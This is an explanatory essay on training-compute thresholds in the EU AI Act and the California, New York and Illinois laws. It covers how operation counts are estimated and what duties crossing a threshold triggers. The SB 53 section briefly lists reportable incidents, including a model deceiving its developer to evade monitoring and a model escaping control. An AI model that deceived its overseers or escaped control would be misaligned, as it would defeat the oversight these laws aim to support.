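# Compute thresholds as screening filters rather than measures of AI risk

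## What a training-compute threshold is

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on developers of artificial intelligence models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. The cutoff is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and ten times higher, 10^26, in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers of models above the cutoff generally have to assess serious risks from those models and disclose what they find. The rules cover large general-purpose models, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first such rule was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

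### Training and the count of operations

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called an architecture. Training sets the parameters. The computer feeds the model a piece of data, such as a sentence without its last word, and the model predicts the missing word. The computer compares the prediction with the real word and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this with more data an enormous number of times. This long first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Developers usually add further stages to make the model fit for use, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its scores guide the changes to its parameters.

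Training a model consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and training compute is the total number of operations it takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on decimal numbers, stored by the computer as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Computers can also do some of this arithmetic on whole numbers, so the American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest early defence of these rules, uses the plain term "operations" for the same reason.

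A FLOP count is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car travels; the speed of the chips is then the speedometer reading. A slow computer running for months can perform as many operations as a fast one running for weeks, and a compute threshold treats the two resulting models alike. Executive Order 14110 had rules of both kinds, one for the total compute used to train a model and another for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.

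Heim and Koessler work through an example with the A100, a processor made by Nvidia for AI work. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a short format common in training. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs

312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A model's training compute is the number of operations one chip performs in a week, multiplied by the number of chips and the number of weeks. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 A100s for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. A run of 10^26 would take about 10,000 A100s for a year. These figures assume that every chip runs at its rated maximum throughout. In practice chips run slower, so a real run needs more chips or more time.

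The developer's choices of model size and amount of data largely determine training compute. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A legislator can therefore set one cutoff instead of separate ones for model size and data. The Commission estimates that training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

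A training-compute count leaves out inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it, although for a popular model inference can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. People disagree about whether to count the stages after pre-training, which is a harder question. Heim and Koessler would leave them out. They argue that research on how compute affects performance has dealt with pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of), and that other companies fine-tune a released model repeatedly, so nobody could keep the total up to date. They grant that the later stages can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Their percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning.

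Lawmakers count more compute than Heim and Koessler do. A recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The enacted text of *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the online legislation archive AGORA, adds up the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore cross California's threshold, but would stay under it on Heim and Koessler's count.

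### Why lawmakers looked at compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the models most able to contribute to large-scale harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and to leave everyone else who trains a model alone. Compute appealed to them because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase training compute, with more parameters and data to match. Researchers call this error the loss and measure it on data that the model did not see in training. The usual fit is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the error that further training could still remove. A developer can therefore predict the loss fairly well before training the model. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks, though that relation is much less smooth, and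 models that do better at practical tasks can usually do more damage if someone misuses them. The case for compute therefore depends on the relations between compute and loss, loss and ability, and ability and danger, and only the first is regular enough to be called a law.

From 2010 to May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, so the newest and most capable models were generally also those trained with the most compute. When the Commission had to decide which models count as general-purpose, it judged that it could not feasibly draw up a precise list of required abilities, and used compute and the type of output instead. It called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and the most suitable one available for now.

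### The cutoffs in law

The table gives the main thresholds as they stand in December 2026. In every row the model has to exceed the figure.

| Law | Cutoff, in operations | Legal effect of exceeding it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer must report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
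| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", and so of systemic risk | Applies since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

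Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office, which ended its lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences. The states kept the 10^26 figure that the order had introduced. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing from the law firm McDermott, traces the number in the Illinois bill to the order. California's legislature had used a compute threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

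The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that New York's original RAISE Act also set a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Lawmakers dropped both provisions in March 2026 in favour of California's wording, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now has the same definition as California, including the rule on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses this definition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm briefing, gives the same 10^26 threshold for the act as passed. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a think tank guide, notes that the federal government does not regulate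 the development of these models, although a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would create a federal definition.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the EU's AI Act in many places but left the cutoff at 10^25, according to the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The same article requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Similarly, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

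The European figure also works differently in law from the American ones. In the three states, the number is part of the definition, so a general model is a frontier model if and only if it is above 10^26. Under the AI Act, a model above the number is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

Compute is never the only condition. The state laws apply to foundation models, which they define as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. They reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language,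 or images or video from text. The 10^23 figure in the revoked American order is unrelated and concerned biology. In the Commission's examples, a system for forecasting the weather or playing chess falls outside the general-purpose rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one narrow task.

### The objection and the defence

Critics object that the number is arbitrary and that compute is not the same as risk. Training runs of 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations would produce practically the same system, yet only the larger one meets the European presumption, and the American states set their threshold ten times higher with much the same dangers in mind. Compute measures what a developer put into a model, but the harm the model can do depends on its abilities, who uses it and the defences it meets. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same abilities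 from fewer operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a similar argument in 2024 and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and described it as a relic of the technology of 2023. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a threshold burdens fairly benign models if it is too broad and lets risky ones through if it is too narrow. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

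Defenders such as Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it may cause. They propose it only as a screening filter, a simple first test that picks out models for closer examination. On this view, the threshold needs only to be easy to apply early and to catch most of the models that need closer examination, because that examination determines which safeguards a model needs.

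## What crossing the threshold triggers

If a compute threshold is only a screening filter, crossing it should start an inquiry into how dangerous a model is without settling the answer. Whether it does so depends on what the law then requires. A duty to tell a regulator that a very large model exists fits this role, but a ban on releasing the model would presume that it is dangerous. The European and Californian laws impose several kinds of duties, and some fit the role of a screening filter much better than others.

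### The argument for a filter

Heim and Koessler divide the design of a threshold into five questions for policymakers: which risks to counter, which models could pose those risks, which metric to use to identify those models, at what value of the metric the risks begin, and what to require of models above that value. In their example, the risk is large-scale harm to society, the models are advanced general-purpose ones, the metric is training compute, the value is 10^26 operations, and the requirements are reporting, evaluation and risk assessment.

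The case for using compute as a filter depends on matching the requirements to the metric. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements than one that tracks the actual risk more closely. A crude metric will always catch some harmless models, but the mistake is small if their developers only have to complete some paperwork and a round of tests, and can stop once the tests come back clean. Lighter requirements also weaken the complaint that the cutoff is arbitrary, because the unfairness of treating two nearly identical models on either side of 10^25 differently depends on how much the treatment differs. Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher cutoff, so that fewer developers have to meet them.

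Heim and Koessler give compute thresholds two functions. The first is to give regulators enough information about the risks of large-scale harm from models above the threshold. A regulator that hears of a training run while it is under way has time to ask questions before the launch. The second is to make companies invest enough in understanding those risks, since finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and time that a company in a hurry may not want to commit. Executive Order 14110 came close to serving only these two functions. Developers had to notify the government of training runs, describe how they protected their models and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The order did not require the protection or the testing itself, although Heim and Koessler note that a company with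 nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Bias in hiring software comes mainly from how an employer uses a model, so the rules should apply to that use. Copyright and privacy problems arise with models of any size, and liability and criminal law should apply regardless of compute. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions above the cutoff, provided that companies can drop any that prove unnecessary. They are also less concerned about firm duties when the cutoff is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies.

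*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why compute should not decide whether a company may go ahead with something dangerous. Many industries have risk acceptance criteria for such decisions. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Each of these criteria combines a harm with its likelihood, while a compute threshold such as 10^25 operations includes neither. So a company cannot justify releasing a model by pointing out that it is below the threshold, and a regulator cannot condemn a model just for being above it. The paper recommends basing decisions to add safeguards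 mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which specific safeguards become necessary.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, recommends using compute first and capability tests second, and calls the compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It grants that tests correspond more closely to risk. But a developer can run them reliably only on a finished model, so if the law relied on test results, the developer could not know beforehand whether the law would apply to it. Tests are also expensive and have no standard method, and it is much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. The article adds that in a negligence case, a court could treat a large amount of training compute as one factor in deciding whether the developer could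 have foreseen the harm.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, asked in 2024 whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on an evaluation of its actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, replies that a government still has to decide which models to evaluate. It proposes that developers test every model above the cutoff for dangerous abilities and that regulators impose restrictions based only on the results. It argues that without a cutoff, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and start-ups could not afford them. The argument is sound as long as thorough tests remain expensive and most models remain harmless. It supports having a cutoff but gives little help in choosing the value.

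### Similar triggers in other fields

Regulators in other fields already use simple numbers to decide what deserves a closer look. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly EU users counts as "very large" and must assess the systemic risks of its service. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data on a large scale. It leaves the exact figure to the member states, which have chosen different ones, so differences like the tenfold gap between the European and American compute cutoffs are not unique to AI.

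These comparisons only partly support the defenders' case. A contaminant's concentration measures the harmful substance itself, whereas training compute is an input to making a model. The platform rule is a closer parallel because it also attaches a legal status and a risk assessment to a round number, and a platform with 45 million users is not necessarily harmful. But the number of users directly shows how many people a platform can affect. AI regulators could count a model's users only after its release, which is too late for a check that should come before it.

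### The procedure under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider shows otherwise.

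Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. *Recital 112*, the explanatory paragraph behind this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the date is early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the official guidelines by the law firm Orrick, notes that the notification may be due before training is complete.

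When it notifies the European Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it can argue, for instance, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the time the model crosses the cutoff until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue.

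Suppose a company crosses the threshold on 1 March, files its notification and arguments on 10 March, and gets the Commission's decision on 1 June. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company's duties end on 1 June. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since 1 March, so a company that put off its evaluations while it waited has been in breach for three months. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

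The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, the amount and quality of its training data, and its number of users. It may also designate a model with systemic risk if the provider failed to notify the Commission about it. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

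The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Commission has accepted any rebuttal, designated any model or published the list.

Classification brings the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. It must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers can show compliance by following the official code of practice. Those that don't follow it must convince the Commission that their own means of compliance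 are adequate.

Crossing the cutoff also affects open-source models, whose parameters anyone may download and reuse. Their providers are normally exempt from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, but they lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk. Companies that adapt somebody else's model mostly avoid the provider's duties, because the Commission treats them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25.

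Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million since enforcement began in August 2026.

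On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could assess models, demand mitigation and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

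### The duties under California's SB 53

Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a general model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The company does not have to tell the state when it starts. The law does not treat this classification as a presumption, and it has no procedure for leaving the class.

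Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on them and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to evade monitoring, where this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model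 will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, has to do considerably more. It must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company

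- decides which abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them
- applies safeguards according to the results
- uses outside assessors
- secures unreleased model parameters against theft
- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The company has to review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) adds that the law protects employees who report safety risks, and that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

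The compute threshold alone therefore does not trigger a risk assessment in California. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has to describe the model and report accidents, but SB 53 does not require it to assess how the model could be misused. That duty also depends on revenue, which indicates whether a company can afford an assessment but has little to do with whether its model needs one. For large companies, the law comes close to Heim and Koessler's scheme, because the operation count only decides whether a company has to make and publish assessments, and safeguards follow from those assessments. The act's stated purpose is to increase transparency. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

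### Testing the duties one by one

Heim and Koessler's rule suggests two questions to ask about each duty. If a thorough examination eventually shows that the model is harmless, was it still reasonable to impose the duty beforehand, and can the developer now stop complying?

| Duty | Reasonable if the model proves harmless? | Can it end? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission | Yes, it costs little | One-off |
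| EU: evaluate the model and assess its risks | Yes, this is how anyone would find out | If the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| EU: mitigate systemic risks | Only if the measures depend on the risks found | If the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| EU: report serious incidents | Yes, there should be few to report | If the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| EU: secure the model and its infrastructure | Doubtful, since good security is expensive | If the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
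| EU: full documentation for open-source models | Doubtful, since the exemption disappears whatever the tests show | If the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| California: transparency and incident reports | Yes, they cost little | No procedure |
| California, large developers: framework and assessments | Yes, since safeguards follow the results | No procedure for the model, but the duty lapses if revenue falls below the line |

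Mandatory mitigation is the clearest problem. If a provider had to install a fixed set of safeguards in every model above 10^25 operations, compute would decide the outcome regardless of what evaluations found. Heim and Koessler admit that the duty to mitigate seems to go beyond what they think a compute threshold should do. They answer that the codes of practice can and should make mitigation depend on the results of evaluations. Article 56 gives this reading some support because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it requires risk management measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. A provider that finds no serious risk would then have little to mitigate. On this reading, the duty is consistent with using compute as a filter, but that depends on how the code and the Commission apply it, since the text of Article 55 would also allow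 a stricter regime.

Security fails the test more clearly, but there is a good reason to require it anyway. Evaluations can start late without losing much, but a developer has to protect a model before the results are in, because a thief who copies the parameters during training keeps them whatever the evaluations find. For this reason Heim and Koessler accept security as a precaution based on compute alone. They would let a company relax it after showing that its model stays below a certain level of ability or is safe on other grounds. The AI Act has no separate procedure for relaxing security, so a provider has to escape the whole classification. The "adequate" protection the Act requires could mean less for a model that turned out to be weak, but that is again a matter of interpretation.

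The open-source rule is harder to justify. The provider of an open model above the threshold has to write documentation that the Act does not require for smaller open models, and evaluation results do not change that unless they overturn the classification. The extra work is modest, though, and documents about how a company built a model could help anyone who examines it later.

California's duties are light but hard to escape, while the EU's are heavier but can in principle be rebutted by a provider. Heim and Koessler recommend duties that are both light and provisional, so each law follows half of their rule. They also argue that stricter requirements call for a higher cutoff, but the two laws have this reversed. The EU requires mitigation and security from 10^25 operations, while California mostly requires disclosure from 10^26. The European right of rebuttal makes up for some of this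 if the Commission accepts rebuttals readily.

### Whether a presumption of systemic risk is a verdict

A critic could accept this in theory and still say that the European presumption works as a verdict in practice. The Act describes a model above the cutoff as one "with systemic risk", and the public list will do the same. Customers and journalists are unlikely to take this to mean that the model is awaiting examination. To rebut the presumption, the provider has to prove the absence of risk, which is hard for any general-purpose system, and the Act describes success as exceptional. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the cutoff. Many of them will be some way behind the most advanced models, so the presumption will be false for them by the Act's own definition. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the cutoff, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing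 so.

Defenders can reply that the label matters less than its consequences. Articles 51, 52 and 55 do not forbid a provider to release a model above the cutoff, and the provider does not need prior approval. The Commission decides separately whether to impose severe measures, such as a restriction or a recall, on a particular model, and its spokesman tied those measures to extreme cases. It is also sensible to put the burden of proof on the provider, because it has the model, the training records and the staff who built it, while the regulator starts with a compute figure and whatever the provider sends.

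This reply is convincing about the consequences but less so about the procedure, mainly because of the timing. Heim and Koessler expect a provider to use its evaluations and risk assessments to show that a model is harmless, and then to drop the extra duties. But the provider has to present its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training ends, when it can have few results from the finished model. Providers of designated models can request a reassessment after six months, but Article 52, as worded, does not extend that right to models that entered the class through the compute figure. The provider most likely to need a reassessment is one whose model turned out weaker than its operation count suggested, and it has no clear way to request one. The Commission could remove most of the difficulty by accepting new arguments once the evaluations are done.

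## How the figure is known before training begins

A provider in the EU may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and a developer comes under California's SB 53 on the day it starts a large enough training run. Both rules depend on a company being able to work out its operation count in advance. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes two ways to do this, one based on the computers that will do the training and the other on the design of the model. The European Commission describes the same two methods in its guidelines and lets providers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough.

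### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rated maximum, and utilisation is the average share of that maximum the chips reach. The earlier example with A100 chips assumed 100 per cent, which no real run achieves, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from the thousands of other chips working on the same model. The reported rates Epoch AI collected for large language models range from 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 per cent when the real figure is unpublished.

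The H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A developer that runs 33,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35 per cent utilisation performs

33,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is just short of the American cutoff of 10^26, which would take about 33,400 chips. The developer knows the number of chips and their peak speed exactly and can plan the training time, so utilisation is the least certain of the four quantities. Reaching 10^26 would take about 39,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and about 23,400 at 50 per cent, the rate in the Commission's examples. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

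### Estimating from the design

The design method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. This takes about 2 operations per parameter, because nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer goes back through the model's layers to find out how to change the parameters. At each layer it calculates two things, how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 operations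 per parameter. Changing the parameters adds little, because developers usually do it only once for a large batch of data.

For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP,

slightly above the American cutoff. A token counts every time the model trains on it. One model in the European Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the calculation uses about 10 trillion.

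The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters should be counted. A model with five trillion parameters that uses one trillion per token needs about as much training compute per token as a dense model with one trillion. Counting all five trillion would overstate the total fivefold.

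Developers also have to agree on what one operation is. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some sources count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's database of models counts the pair as two, because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds. A developer that counted it as one would replace the 6 in the formula with a 3 and report half as many operations.

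A developer can combine the two methods to plan a run. Training the model with one trillion active parameters would take 33,400 H100s about 102 days at 35 per cent utilisation, or about 143 days at 25 per cent.

### Why developers make the estimate anyway

A company needs this figure for its own budget, whether or not a law requires it. A run on 33,400 chips for 100 days uses about 80 million chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour, the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 and called rather optimistic, the run costs about $144 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which implies that the chips run at about 70 per cent of their peak speed. That speed is uncertain and can double the cost, so a company has good reason to estimate it carefully before committing the money.

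The company also has to arrange most of the compute well ahead. Epoch AI found that growth in training compute came from yearly increases that were typically 1.69-fold in the number of chips per run, 1.53-fold in the length of runs and 1.41-fold in hardware speed. To use more chips for longer, a developer has to buy them or reserve them from a cloud company. It then uses scaling laws to help divide the available compute between a larger model and more data. The developer therefore has to work out the run's total compute, which is the number a threshold applies to, near the start of the project.

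### What a developer and a regulator can do with an early figure

Knowing the figure early matters most for security, which is needed before the evaluations. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and a recital of the AI Act calls for adequate cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle where appropriate. A provider that learned only after months of training that its model was covered would have missed the chance to protect the parameters during those months. With an early estimate, it can strengthen its security before the run starts.

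The developer can also use the months of training to prepare evaluations. It can hire specialists in biology or computer security, arrange access for outside testers, and test partly trained versions of the model. California may soon require something like this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that companies undergo independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". A state can require outside testing during training only if it knows by then which companies the requirement covers. A regulator that receives early notice can use the same months to find qualified staff.

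### When other measures become available

Heim and Koessler compare training compute with other measures a regulator could use. Some track risk more closely, but most of those become available later. The table follows their assessment and adds forecasts where Heim and Koessler discuss them.

| Measure | Before training | After training, before release |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good estimate | Final count |
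| Parameters and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| Loss | Forecast | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Unreliable forecast | Yes |
| Effective compute | Unreliable forecast | Yes |
| Number of users | No | Sometimes |
| Estimates of risk | Possible, but very uncertain | Possible, but very uncertain |
| Actual harm | No | No |

Effective compute is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improvements in training methods. It accounts for developers getting more out of each operation over time, but calculating it requires measuring the model's performance. A developer can forecast a model's loss from scaling laws, but forecasts of particular abilities are much less reliable, and Heim and Koessler point out that forecasters often disagree widely. The Commission nevertheless accepts forecasts of results on benchmarks, which are standard tests,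 when a provider argues that its model should not be in the systemic-risk class, and the provider has little other evidence to offer before training.

User numbers become available even later. Under the AI Act's criteria for designating models, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Risk estimates are the exception to this pattern, because a company can in principle estimate the probability and severity of harm at any time. But general-purpose AI has a short history and an enormous number of possible accidents and misuses, so the estimates rest on expert judgement. A company and a regulator could reach very different numbers even if both calculated correctly. Risk estimates may help with decisions about safeguards, but they are a poor way to decide which companies a law covers.

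Early availability alone does not justify choosing compute, since a developer also knows the number of parameters and the amount of data before training. Both are weaker guides to what a model can do. A mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase the number of parameters without a matching gain in ability, and developers can remove some parameters from a finished model with little loss. More data helps little if the data is bad, and researchers have no standard measure of data quality. Compute does not reflect data quality either, but in Heim and Koessler's ranking it tracks risk somewhat better than the parameter count does.

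A company's revenue or number of employees is also known in advance. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 said that training compute may be the "most attractive option" and cautioned against company-level measures because they might miss key developers. A small company with rich investors, for example, can train a very large model before it has earned anything.

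### California's criteria for revising its definitions

California has written the advantage of early knowledge into law. Section 22757.14 of its Business and Professions Code, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, tells the department what to consider when it reviews the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year. Three of the criteria concern how easy a definition is to apply:

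- how far a person can determine, before beginning to train or deploy a model, whether the definition will cover them, with earlier determinations preferred
- how complex the determination is, with simpler ones preferred
- whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

The department must also consider stakeholder input and similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as California's purposes allow. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the review is meant to keep the law's scope from growing by accident as cheaper computing brings more developers over the threshold.

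Training compute does well on all three criteria. A definition based on capability evaluations would do badly, because evaluations need a trained model and have no standard method. But the same section requires the definition of a frontier model to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If operation counts stopped identifying those models well, the department would have to weigh accuracy against the ability to make early, simple determinations, and the statute does not rank them. Coverage was still unsettled in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed the choice of companies among the main design decisions in carrying out SB 53.

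One drawback of California's revenue test, compared with its compute test, is that a company's status can change during a training run, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose a developer has revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026. If it starts training a frontier model in October 2026, it is not yet a large frontier developer, but it becomes one on 1 January 2027. Its accountants will foresee this, though perhaps not when the company first plans the run.

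### When a European provider has to estimate and notify

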